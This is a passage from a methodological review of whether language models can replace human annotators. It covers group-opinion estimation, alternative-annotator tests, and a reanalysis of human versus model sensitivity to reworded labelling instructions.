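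Matching human agreement is also easy when that agreement is poor. The coders agreed no better than chance about emotive rhetoric, which is probably the closest of the 14 concepts to the emotion task, so a program that answered at random would have matched them as well as they matched one another. Matching the coders is more impressive for negative campaigning, but they rarely disagreed about it.

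All 14 tasks require a yes or no answer under a written rule, so the results are also limited as evidence about POPQUORN's five-point ratings of personal opinion. The coders had no training or trial round, and an experienced team might have agreed more and set a higher standard for the models. The codebooks could also have favoured the models slightly, since GPT-5.5 helped draft them from the published articles. Repeating the analysis with three papers' original codebooks gave the same main findings, which partly addresses this concern.

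### Estimating what a group thinks

For matters of opinion, the case against human precedence is partly statistical. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the target as the average judgement of a whole group, such as all women in the United States. A few members of the group can only estimate that average, and a model can estimate it too, so it makes sense to ask which estimate is usually closer.

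Suppose that people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1. As an estimate of the population mean, the average rating of five randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/5, or 0.2, and the average of ten has 0.1. A model that always rates the comment 0.4 above the population mean has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. On average, the model is less accurate than a panel of ten but more accurate than a panel of up to six, even though each person reports an honest opinion and the model has none.

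Amin and colleagues also consider people who guess what a group thinks instead of giving their own opinion. Guesses can be biased, and people who guess can make the same mistake. The expected squared error for the average of k estimates is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

where V is the variance of a single estimate and γ is the correlation between the estimators' errors. Adding estimators shrinks only the last term. A model gives almost the same answer each time, so its V is small and asking it again achieves little, but its bias remains.

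On a yes-or-no question, a model does not have to be very accurate to estimate a group's opinion better than a small panel does. If a group splits 60–40 over whether a comment is toxic, the share among five members picked at random has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5, or 0.048, so a model does better if its estimate is within 22 percentage points of the group's actual split. When 95% of the group agree, it has to be within 10 points. A model's advantage over a small panel is therefore likely to be largest on the comments that divide people most.

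Amin and colleagues tested the argument on 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each group (women, men and non-binary people) said whether they found a comment toxic, and the share who did served as the correct answer. Other people and a range of models then estimated that share without seeing the answers. For each group, a single estimate from one of the GPT models tested was more accurate than a single person's. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would object. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as good as the average of three to five women's own answers.

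People had particular trouble estimating the answers of groups other than their own, especially when women estimated men's answers. Amin and colleagues suggest that an outsider may picture the wrong members of a group and also misjudge how those members would react, and that the two errors are often in the same direction. Two errors of 0.2 in the same direction add up to 0.4, which gives a squared error of 0.16, twice the 0.08 from squaring each error separately and adding the results. The researchers argue that a model's two errors come from different stages of training and are less likely to reinforce each other. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the total bias, so it cannot show that the two errors combine in this way.

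Amin and colleagues also report limits to this advantage. They tested a model on narrower groups using DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that more than 100 people had rated for safety. The model's errors grew as the groups became more specific, for example when education was added to race and gender, and generally grew as the groups became rarer. DICES-350 has no human guesses to compare with the model's. In the toxicity data, however, people were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

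Turning on a model's reasoning mode also made some estimates worse. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models had shifted from estimating how people would answer to deciding whether a comment met the criteria for toxicity. Ni and colleagues saw something similar in DeepSeek-R1.

### Where the statistical argument stops

The average can hide the disagreement a researcher wants to study. On a scale from 1 to 5, a comment that half of a group rates 1 and the other half rates 5 has the same average as one that everybody rates 3. The toxicity experiment avoids this problem because the average of yes-or-no answers is the share who said yes, but the share for women as a whole does not show which women objected.

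A model that is more accurate than human raters on single comments can also be much less accurate on the average of a whole collection. Suppose a researcher estimates the average offensiveness of 10,000 comments by asking a different person to rate each one. With the standard deviation of 1 from the earlier example, individual differences largely cancel, and the average will typically be off by about 0.01. If the model rates every comment 0.4 too high, its average is off by 0.4. Social scientists often need such averages to compare forums or track changes over time, and for them a few thousand human ratings may be far more useful than a model that is more accurate than five people on any given comment.

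Researchers could also use those ratings to correct the model, as Mehrotra and colleagues propose. Five ratings for each of several hundred comments can give a good estimate of the model's average bias, which researchers can subtract if the bias is similar in the unrated texts.

The statistical argument still treats people's opinions as the target. Amin and colleagues could tell that a model's estimate was good only because they had at least 50 answers from the group concerned. Their results are a reason to distrust a panel of five as a reference for single texts, but not a reason to put a model's estimate above the opinion of the group itself.

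### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same texts, usually 50 to 100. The researcher then sets one annotator aside and checks, for each text, whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the remaining annotators' labels. For categories, the closer label is the one that more of the remaining annotators chose. For ratings, it is the one with the smaller average squared distance from theirs.

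Suppose that, out of 100 texts, Carla and the model are equally close on 70, the model is closer on 14 and Carla is closer on 16. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Carla on 84% of the texts, and Carla does at least as well as the model on 86%. The test subtracts an allowance from Carla's figure because a model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The model beats Carla if a t-test shows that its 84% is significantly higher than her reduced figure.

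With the allowance for crowd workers, the model has to beat 76%. The difference of 8 points is about one and a half times its standard error, so the result is not significant and the model does not beat Carla. If Carla were an expert, the model would have to beat only 66%, and the same labels would clearly beat hers. An expert is easier to replace because the allowance reflects how much money and effort the model saves, and experts are expensive. Part of the verdict is therefore a judgement about cost, which a researcher should state openly.

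The researcher repeats the comparison, setting aside each annotator in turn. Running several tests raises the chance that the model wins at least one by luck, so the researcher applies a correction that keeps the expected share of wins that are false to at most 5%. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best models. These are the results for six of the more subjective tasks, with no examples in the prompt.

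| Task | Annotators | Agreement between annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | κ = 0.74 | 5 of 6 |
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | Crowd workers | r = 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | Experts | κ = 0.53 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of a prompt | Skilled annotators | r = 0.41 | 2 of 6 |
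| Quality of a summary | Experts | r = 0.74 | 0 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | κ = 0.49 | 0 of 6 |

(Here κ is Fleiss' kappa and r is the average correlation between annotators.)

Two models passed on summaries once their prompts included four examples. For nine of the ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found a model that passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was the dataset comparing chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a task. For the replies to teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

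The test gives precedence to the other annotators as a group rather than to any single annotator. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible model always gives the majority label. Such a model gets a perfect score without ever reporting a minority view. They acknowledge that this is a problem for hate speech and offensive language, where often only a single sensitive annotator from an underrepresented group notices the offence. They suggest giving more weight to such annotators, or to texts that even one person flagged, but someone then has to decide whose judgement deserves it.

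Lopsided labels cause a further problem. Suppose annotators call 30% of replies ironic and agree with a kappa of 0.20. When one of them calls a reply ironic, each of the others agrees only 44% of the time. A program that always answers "not ironic" would give the same answer as the annotator on 70% of the replies and would usually be closer to the others on the rest, so it would probably pass. Calderon and colleagues admit that a constant answer can succeed when one label dominates, and propose giving more weight to texts whose majority label is rarer.

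### A later version, tried on irony

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use Krippendorff's alpha instead of comparing the model with individual annotators. They draw three human labels for each text, swap one for the model's and check how far alpha falls. They repeat this 300 times with resampled texts and labels. The model passes if alpha reliably falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which they measure as 1 minus alpha. The method doesn't need the same people to label every text, so it suits surveys like EPIC.

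The test also rejects the program that always answers "not ironic". In the example above, swapping in its labels would reduce alpha from 0.20 to about 0.03, well below the rule's minimum of 0.12. On the real EPIC data, where human alpha was also 0.20, five of the 11 models tested raised it slightly, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite raising it most, to 0.24. Gemma-3-4B and two small Llama models lowered it to between −0.06 and 0.02. The better models therefore agreed with the annotators at least as well as another annotator would, although an alpha of 0.20 is the lowest at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test.

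Omar and colleagues found that four models passed on conversational safety in DICES-350 when they used each model's best prompt and drew labels from all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three all failed among Latinx annotators. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests a model has many chances to fail one by accident. But passing the pooled test does not guarantee that a model suits each group.

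Omar and colleagues say that their test cannot detect errors that models share with people. They could compare its results with correct answers only for a set of labelled photographs. On those photographs, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

### Checking each task separately

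In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a model on each new task, citing earlier evidence that performance depends heavily on what it has to label. Their task was to classify sentences from TED talks by whether they express a feeling, judge a person's behaviour or character, or evaluate a thing. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled 22 talks, two students to a talk, and did not reach high agreement despite a semester of training. A senior linguist labelled 440 sentences from the talks. The models matched the linguist better than they matched the students, reaching an F-score of up to 0.77 after extra training.

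The result can support either side of the dispute. If the linguist was right, the students' labels were a poor reference, and a researcher who relied on them would have underrated the models. But Imamovic and colleagues treat one person's labels as the gold standard, so they cannot tell how often a second expert would have agreed with the model. None of the students spoke English as a first language, and most were native German speakers, which may have made fine distinctions harder for them.

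The advice to test each task is sound in any case. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, all 11 text models passed the test for star ratings of restaurants and none passed it for the severity of hate speech. Agreement between people, measured by alpha, was 0.72 for the first task and 0.53 for the second, but it did not reliably predict whether models would pass. For ratings of how lonely a writer was, alpha between people was 0.90, and swapping in the best model's labels reduced it to 0.61.

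## A direct test: the same rewordings given to people and to five models

Researchers usually count it as a fault when a model changes its label because someone reworded the instruction, but survey methodologists treat the same change in people as an ordinary question effect. To know whether models are unusually sensitive, we need to know how much the same rewording would change people's labels. Li and colleagues measured this in a December 2025 paper. They gave five models reworded instructions for all four labelling tasks, and gave people some of the same instructions for offensiveness and emotion. They tested only models on politeness and irony because human answers are expensive.

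The texts came from POPQUORN, EPIC and crowd-enVENT, but the human labels were new. (In a preprint from September 2025, Li and colleagues had tested fewer wordings on people and found nearly the same averages.)

### Changes that should and should not matter

For each task, Li and colleagues wrote a base instruction and between 40 and 42 variants of it. The base instruction for offensiveness is "How would you rate the offensiveness of the following text", with five labels from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The researchers sorted the variants in advance into neutral ones, which they expected to make little difference to people, and sensitive ones, which they expected to matter.

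| Category | What changes | Example from the offensiveness task |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Form of the request | "Please rate" instead of "How would you rate" |
| Neutral | Order of the labels | "very offensive" comes first |
| Neutral | A synonym | "judge" instead of "rate" |
| Neutral | A conjunction | "and" instead of "or" before the last label |
| Neutral | Spelling | "offensiv" in every label |
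| Neutral | Capitals or punctuation | "VERY OFFENSIVE" |
| Sensitive | The labels themselves | A scale from 1 to 7 |
| Sensitive | Definitions | A sentence explaining each label |
| Sensitive | An extra request | A confidence score or a justification |
| Sensitive | Emotional wording | "Please be careful with your rating" |

Label order is an odd fit for the neutral group, because survey researchers have long known that the order of answer options affects people's answers, as Li and colleagues themselves mention.

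Some of the sensitive changes alter the question itself, so a large shift in answers after one of them is not a fault in a person or a model. One politeness variant offers "very impolite", "impolite", "neutral", "polite" and "very polite", so the middle option no longer describes a polite email. One emotion variant replaces fear with terror, sadness with grief and relief with release. Someone who thinks the writer was slightly afraid has good reason to choose "fear" but avoid "terror".

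### What the models did

The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon3-7B and Mistral-7B, all of which researchers can download and run. Li and colleagues dropped a text if any model, under any wording, failed to give 100 usable answers within 500 attempts. That left 9,329 texts, which works out to nearly 200 million answers.

They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the answers under each variant with those under the base instruction. The table gives each model's average score for the neutral variants, then for the sensitive ones.

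| Model | Offensiveness | Politeness | Irony | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.31 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.14 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.11 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.17 |

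(For emotion, the printed averages for sensitive variants are up to 0.02 lower than the scores for the individual variants imply.)

On every task, the sensitive variants affected every model more than the neutral ones did. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest Llama, had the lowest average in seven of the eight comparisons.

New labels caused the largest shifts. When Mixtral rated politeness with the numbers 1 to 5 instead of five phrases, its score was 0.76, which means its answers under the two wordings hardly overlapped. Mistral-7B scored 0.65 when it rated offensiveness from 1 to 4. This second score is harder to interpret because the paper does not explain how the four options map to the original five, so part of the shift may come from the conversion.

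Several neutral changes also had large effects. Reversing the order of the politeness labels gave scores from 0.17 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.60 for Mixtral. The irony task has only two labels, yet putting "not ironic" first moved Mistral-7B by 0.48. Llama-3.1-8B moved by 0.38 when the labels contained the misspelling "ironc", 0.22 with "ironik" and 0.17 with "irnoic". Asking a model to be careful made little difference on any task, with scores between 0.03 and 0.11.

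The models tended to react to the same changes. Li and colleagues ranked the variants by how much they changed each model's output and correlated the rankings. For emotion, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. They were lower for the other tasks, with a minimum of 0.41 for irony.

### Ten instructions, ten people per text

For the human survey, Li and colleagues used the base instruction and nine variants for each of the two tasks. They selected about a tenth of the texts, roughly 150 comments and 120 event descriptions, with equal numbers for each original label. Ten people labelled each text under each instruction.

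The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, with English as their first language and an approval rate above 99% on earlier work. Each answered two attention checks and labelled 20 texts, so about 75 people saw each wording of the offensiveness task and about 60 saw each wording of the emotion task. The instruction appeared again above every text, and nobody saw more than one wording of the same task. The survey cost £2,400.

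The average distance from the base instruction was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that the human answers were less stable, probably because the samples were smaller, but also depended less on the wording.

Li and colleagues also used chi-squared tests to check whether each variant had changed people's answers. For each text, the test compares the number of people who chose each label under the two wordings with the numbers expected if the wording made no difference. They then added up the results over all texts. The last two columns below give the distances for people and the average distance for the five models on the same texts.

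| Task and change | χ² | Significance | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offensiveness** | | | | |
| Labels in reverse order | 607.2 | p < 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| "and" instead of "or" | 562.9 | none | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Misspelt labels | 511.3 | none | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Labels in capitals | 529.4 | none | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Labels from "not offensive" to "extreme" | 621.4 | p < 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
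| Scale from 1 to 7 | 704.2 | p < 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Definitions of the task and labels | 631.8 | p < 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Confidence score | 612.2 | p < 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Request to be careful | 530.9 | none | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| **Emotion** | | | | |
| Labels in shuffled order | 360.8 | none | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| "and" instead of "or" | 425.4 | none | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Misspelt labels | 469.9 | p < 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
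| Labels in capitals | 404.8 | none | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Near-synonyms as labels | 766.7 | p < 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Definition of the task | 372.9 | none | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Confidence score | 390.4 | none | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Justification | 427.2 | none | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Request to be careful | 465.2 | p < 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Eight of the 18 changes had a significant effect on people, and six of those were changes to the labels, their order or their definitions. This makes sense because participants saw the same instruction 20 times. Li and colleagues suspect that some stopped reading it once they knew the task, but those participants would still have had to look at the answer options. A model, by contrast, processes the whole instruction on every run.

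According to the abstract, typographical errors and reversed label order affect people less than they affect models. People were still affected by some of these changes. Reversing the labels significantly changed their offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels significantly changed their choice of emotion labels. The results may have differed between the tasks because the changes did. The misspelt offensiveness labels only dropped the final "e" from "offensive", and people were unaffected. The emotion variant altered every label except "joy", with options such as "pried", "angr" and "turst". The changes in order also differed, because the offensiveness labels form a scale, which was reversed, whereas the 13 emotions were shuffled from one arbitrary order to another.

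Asking people to justify their emotion labels doubled the median time from about 8 minutes to 16 but didn't significantly change the labels. This is mildly reassuring for surveys that don't ask for reasons, since it suggests that more thought wouldn't change people's choices much.

People and models were to some extent sensitive to the same changes. For offensiveness, the ranking of the nine variants by χ² for people has a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking by average distance for models. For emotion, the correlation is only 0.32, mainly because shuffling the labels affected only the models and the request to be careful affected only the people. Both correlations are very uncertain because each task had only nine variants.

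### How far to trust the tests

Eighteen tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average if no wording had any effect, so eight significant results are unlikely to be all due to chance. But Li and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and some individual results are weak. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0028 here. The results for the 1-to-7 scale and the near-synonyms meet this threshold, but those for reversed labels, the confidence score and the request to be careful do not. The remaining three, including the misspelt emotion labels, have p-values between 0.001 and 0.01, so they may or may not meet it.

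The tests also treat the texts as independent, although each person labelled 20 of them. If the people who saw one wording happened to be hard to offend, their ratings would shift on many comments at once. This makes large χ² values more likely by chance than the tests assume.

A rough calculation indicates which results could be affected by dependence between texts. When a wording has no effect, χ² should on average equal its degrees of freedom. The paper does not report these, but its significance levels imply about 535 for offensiveness and 400 for emotion. The non-significant results average 534 and 397, almost exactly as expected if those changes had no effect. If the texts were independent, χ² for offensiveness would have a standard deviation of about 33. It is 72 above the expected value for reversed labels, or about two standard deviations, and 169 above for the 1-to-7 scale, or about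 five. If dependence between texts doubled the standard deviation, the effect of reversed labels would no longer be significant, but that of the 1-to-7 scale still would.

Sparse counts are another weakness. The usual rule of thumb for chi-squared tests is an expected count of at least five in each cell. Ten people choosing among five labels give an average of two per label, and with 13 emotions the average is below one. Adding up many such tables does not necessarily make the p-values accurate.

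Li and colleagues could address both problems with a permutation test. They would randomly reassign the people who saw either of two wordings between those wordings, repeat this many times, and count how often χ² was at least as large as the observed value. Keeping each person's 20 answers together would preserve the dependence between them.

### The sampling floor

Replacing "or" with "and" before the last label is a trivial change, and it showed no effect in the tests. Yet the human answers to the offensiveness question differed by 0.31 from those under the base instruction. For the wordings that did have a significant effect, the difference was only 0.32 to 0.35. So nearly all of the average difference of 0.32 must have come from something other than the wording.

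The main cause is chance variation between small groups. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) approximates how large the divergence tends to be between random sequences. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann, 2015) likewise shows that two finite samples from one distribution have a positive divergence on average, and this average is the sampling floor.

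To estimate the floor, it helps to write the divergence in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread over the labels:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

M is again the average of the two distributions. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all labels are equally common. Small samples tend to underestimate entropy, partly because they miss rare labels. If 5% of people would choose a label, a group of ten will miss it 60% of the time.

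Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, give a standard correction for this. With k labels and n answers, the entropy of the sample is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n). M combines both samples and therefore contains 2n answers, so its entropy is too low by only half as much, (k − 1)/(4n). If both groups really have the same distribution, with entropy H, the expected divergence is

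[H − (k − 1)/(4n)] − [H − (k − 1)/(2n)] = (k − 1)/(4n)

For five labels and ten people, this is 4/40, or 0.1, and its square root is 0.32. For 100 model runs, it is 4/400, or 0.01, and its square root is 0.1.

The formula is designed for large samples, so it is only approximate for ten answers. With two equally popular labels, it gives 0.025, while the exact figure is 0.027. If only 5% of people choose one of the two labels, the exact figure is 0.023.

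The formula also assumes that people use all k labels for each text. If they spread their answers evenly over all 13 emotions, the floor would be 0.3, with a square root of 0.55. The actual scores were close to 0.32, which suggests that people typically used four or five emotions per text. Models often use even fewer. The square root of the floor is 0.05 for a model that splits its answers between two labels, and zero for one that always gives the same answer. This fits the models' scores of 0.02 to 0.10 when "and" replaced "or".

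### Plain divergences or square roots

The comparison with the floor depends on which form of the divergence the paper reports. Mixtral's score of 0.79 rules out the plain natural-log form, but not the plain base-2 form. If 0.32 is a plain base-2 divergence, it is more than twice the floor, and the wording seems to matter a great deal. If it is the square root of a natural-log divergence, it is almost exactly at the floor.

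Their chi-squared results allow a check. For two samples of n answers each, the plain divergence in natural-log units lies between χ²/(4n) and 1.39 times that. For "and" instead of "or", χ² was 562.9 over about 150 comments, or 3.75 per comment. With ten answers per sample, the average plain divergence must lie between 0.094 and 0.130, or between 0.14 and 0.19 in base 2. The reported 0.31 is much too high for either. The square roots of the natural-log limits are 0.31 and 0.36.

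The reported scores are therefore almost certainly square roots. Natural logarithms fit better than base 2, which would put the square roots between 0.37 and 0.43. An average of square roots is slightly lower than the square root of an average, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The maximum on this scale is 0.83, so Mixtral's 0.76 for politeness was close to complete separation.

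Taking the square root also makes the floor fall more slowly as samples grow. Zunino, Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance*, confirmed in simulations that the square root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when both samples have the same source. To halve the human floor of about 0.3, Li and colleagues would have needed 40 people per text and wording instead of ten.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing ten human answers with 100 model answers can inflate the human scores, and call for better calibration. A good start would be to draw ten of each model's 100 answers at random and recalculate its scores. For people, a second group could answer under the base instruction, and the distance between the two groups would measure the floor, meaning the distance that appears without any rewording. Zunino and colleagues use a simpler version of this idea in their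 own field, measuring the distance between two shuffled copies of the same data and counting only what exceeds it.

### People and models after allowing for the floor

One can also estimate the effect of wording from the published scores. Each score is the square root of a divergence, and the floor adds to the divergence, so the score and the floor have to be squared before subtracting. The variants without a significant effect on people average 0.30 for offensiveness and 0.31 for emotion, which are reasonable estimates of the floor. For the 1-to-7 scale, this gives 0.35² − 0.30² = 0.0325, whose square root is 0.18. The table applies the same correction to all eight changes that had a significant effect. The models' floor is small enough to ignore here.

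| Change | People, floor removed | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: labels in reverse order | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Offensiveness: labels from "not offensive" to "extreme" | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Offensiveness: scale from 1 to 7 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Offensiveness: definitions | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Offensiveness: confidence score | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Emotion: misspelt labels | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Emotion: near-synonyms as labels | 0.31 | 0.42 |
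| Emotion: request to be careful | 0.14 | 0.07 |

These estimates are rough because rounding in the published scores could shift most of them by 0.01 or 0.02, and choosing only the significant results probably makes them somewhat too high. Still, for seven of the eight changes, people's answers changed less than the models' did, often about half as much. The abstract's claim about misspellings and label order is therefore probably right, even though the uncorrected scores for the two significant cases are higher for people than for the models.

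The floor also makes people's scores look more uniform than they are, because a small real shift barely changes a score that is already 0.3. Adding a floor of 0.1 to the models' squared scores for offensiveness narrows their range from 0.06–0.47 to 0.32–0.57, which is still much wider than the human range of 0.29–0.35. Sample size therefore explains part of the smaller standard deviation for people, but not all of it.

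Ten people are far too few to detect shifts of this size on a single text. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* how many answers are enough to identify which of two known distributions produced them. For an error rate of at most 5%, the number is about 3 divided by the plain divergence in natural-log units. That is about 240 answers for a shift the size of the one from reversing the labels, 90 for the 1-to-7 scale and 30 for the near-synonyms. Li and colleagues could detect effects on people only by combining the texts, so they cannot tell from their data which comments people rate differently when the labels are reversed.

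χ² and the divergence also don't show the direction of the shifts. A researcher using POPQUORN would want to know whether reversed labels make people rate comments as more or less offensive, and by how many points. The average ratings under each wording would show both.

### The distance between people and models

Li and colleagues also compared people's answers with each model's, pairing every human wording with every model wording. The distances were about 0.4 to 0.65. By the same reasoning as before, the floor for ten human answers and 100 model answers is (k − 1)/8 × (1/10 + 1/100). For five labels this is 0.055, with a square root of 0.23. Sampling therefore explains only a small part of the distance between people and models.

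Much of the rest may arise because people's answers vary more than a model's. Suppose ten people split 6, 2, 1, 1, 0 over the five labels, and a model gives the most popular label in all 100 runs. The square-root distance is 0.40, even though the model's label always matches the majority's. At a temperature of 0.6, models often repeat the same label, so a distance of 0.4 or 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a model misjudged the texts.

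This complicates the paper's suggestion that small models may imitate people better than large ones. On offensiveness under the base instruction, Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were closest to people, at 0.51 and 0.52, compared with 0.59 for Llama-3.3-70B. The small models may understand offence better, or they may give more varied answers. On emotion, however, Llama-3.3-70B was the closest of the five, at 0.45.

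Li and colleagues also report that people and models agree better when both receive the same wording, so they recommend consistent instructions. The advantage is clearest when the labels change. When Llama-3.1-8B used the 1-to-7 scale for offensiveness, its distance from people using the same scale was 0.51, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for people using other wordings. Matching the wording did not help for the base instruction, where the distance was 0.52 with the same wording and averaged 0.52 with the others. Using the same labels for people and models is sensible anyway, since it avoids converting one scale into another.

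Asking for a justification also brought most models' emotion labels closer to people's. Mixtral's distance from people who saw the base instruction fell from 0.56 to 0.50, and Mistral-7B's fell from 0.55 to 0.49. These people had not given justifications, so the improvement came from a change in the models' answers, not from giving models and people the same instruction.

### The choice of wordings and models

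Li and colleagues chose six of the nine variants for each task by their effects on models: two with the largest effects, two with the smallest and two in between. Each pair had one variant from the neutral category and one from the sensitive category. They chose the other three from the remaining types, for changes they considered notable for people. This is a sensible way to cover a wide range with a small budget, but it makes the comparison of standard deviations unfair, because variants chosen for their very different effects on models will produce varied model scores. A selection based on people's reactions might have included changes that people notice and models ignore, such as the request to be careful in the emotion task.

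The selection probably raised the models' average as well. The five models averaged about 0.16 over all 42 offensiveness variants, but 0.26 over the nine in the human survey. For emotion, the figures are about 0.13 and 0.17. The human survey also used a different mix of texts, which may explain part of the increase.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Li and colleagues left out commercial models because their results would have been harder to reproduce. Newer and larger models may well be steadier, since the largest Llama was less sensitive than the smallest on every average. But Mixtral, which is larger than the three smallest models, had the highest averages of all five on politeness.

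## Other comparisons of people and models under changed instructions

Researchers compared models with survey respondents before anyone gave both the same labelling instructions. In 2024, Tjuatja and co-authors reworded survey questions in ways known to change people's answers, such as reversing the order of the answer options or inviting agreement. The models' answers often changed, but not consistently in the same direction as people's. Typing errors in the questions also affected the models' answers, though they have little effect on people's.

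People tend to agree with whatever a question states, an effect of roughly 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five newer models for the same tendency on legal text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. A neutral question offered two options, and other versions asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it. In English, GPT-4o chose the second option for 37% of the texts when asked the neutral question, but rejected the first option for 63% when asked simply whether it was right.

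The counts do not seem to support Braun's conclusion that models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means. When the question is "Do you disagree?", "no" supports the first option, so GPT-4o would have said "no" for 63% of the texts if it had kept to the answers it gave under the neutral wording. It said "no" for only 43%, and the other four models also said it less often than their neutral answers implied. In English, every rewording made the models reject the first option more often, roughly the opposite of the human tendency.

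*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions about values and trust, and found that all of them preferred the last option. Moving an answer from first place to last made models choose it between 5% and about 2,000% more often. This makes it less likely that the neutral question favoured whichever option came first. People tend to favour early options when they read a questionnaire and late ones when they hear the options read out, so the models resembled telephone respondents more than online annotators. Neither study surveyed people. Both relied on what survey researchers had found with other questions, so they can't show how much more or less a model changes than a person would on the same task.

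### Seven models and twelve task designs

Reiter and colleagues had a better human comparison because they used the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had given to people in five layouts. Seven models labelled the tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 prompt designs. Reiter and colleagues put the two categories in one prompt, with either one first, or in separate calls. They also presented tweets singly or in batches of six, and requested a confidence score in half of the designs. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, so the experiment tests the structure of the task and leaves out most of the rewording that Li and colleagues studied.

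Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, at a temperature of 1. The table gives each model's average kappas and, in the last row, the medians over all comparisons.

| Model | Same design, repeated runs | Different designs | Human majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
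| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Random variation between runs explains little of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, because Reiter and colleagues took the most common of the three labels before comparing designs. Llama 4's labels were almost identical across runs, but changed between designs about as much as Mistral Medium 3.5's did.

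The agreement of 0.54 with the human majority is low compared with the other two figures, but the human labels were not very stable. In the original experiment, majority labels from different layouts agreed with one another at 0.48 to 0.74. The models' labels were more stable, agreeing at 0.76 across different designs.

The comparison gives a different result for the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful, because many of the differences between two small groups of annotators cancel out. If the groups disagree on 600 of the 3,000 tweets, with 300 differences in each direction, they label the same share offensive. A model that changes only 150 labels, all from "not offensive" to "offensive", raises its share by 5 percentage points. A model can therefore keep more of its labels than a panel of people does and still give a less stable estimate of that share.

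People never had to give confidence scores, so the fairest comparison leaves out the six designs that requested them. These are the standard deviations of the estimated share, in percentage points:

| | People, five layouts | Models, six designs |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.31 | 4.63 |
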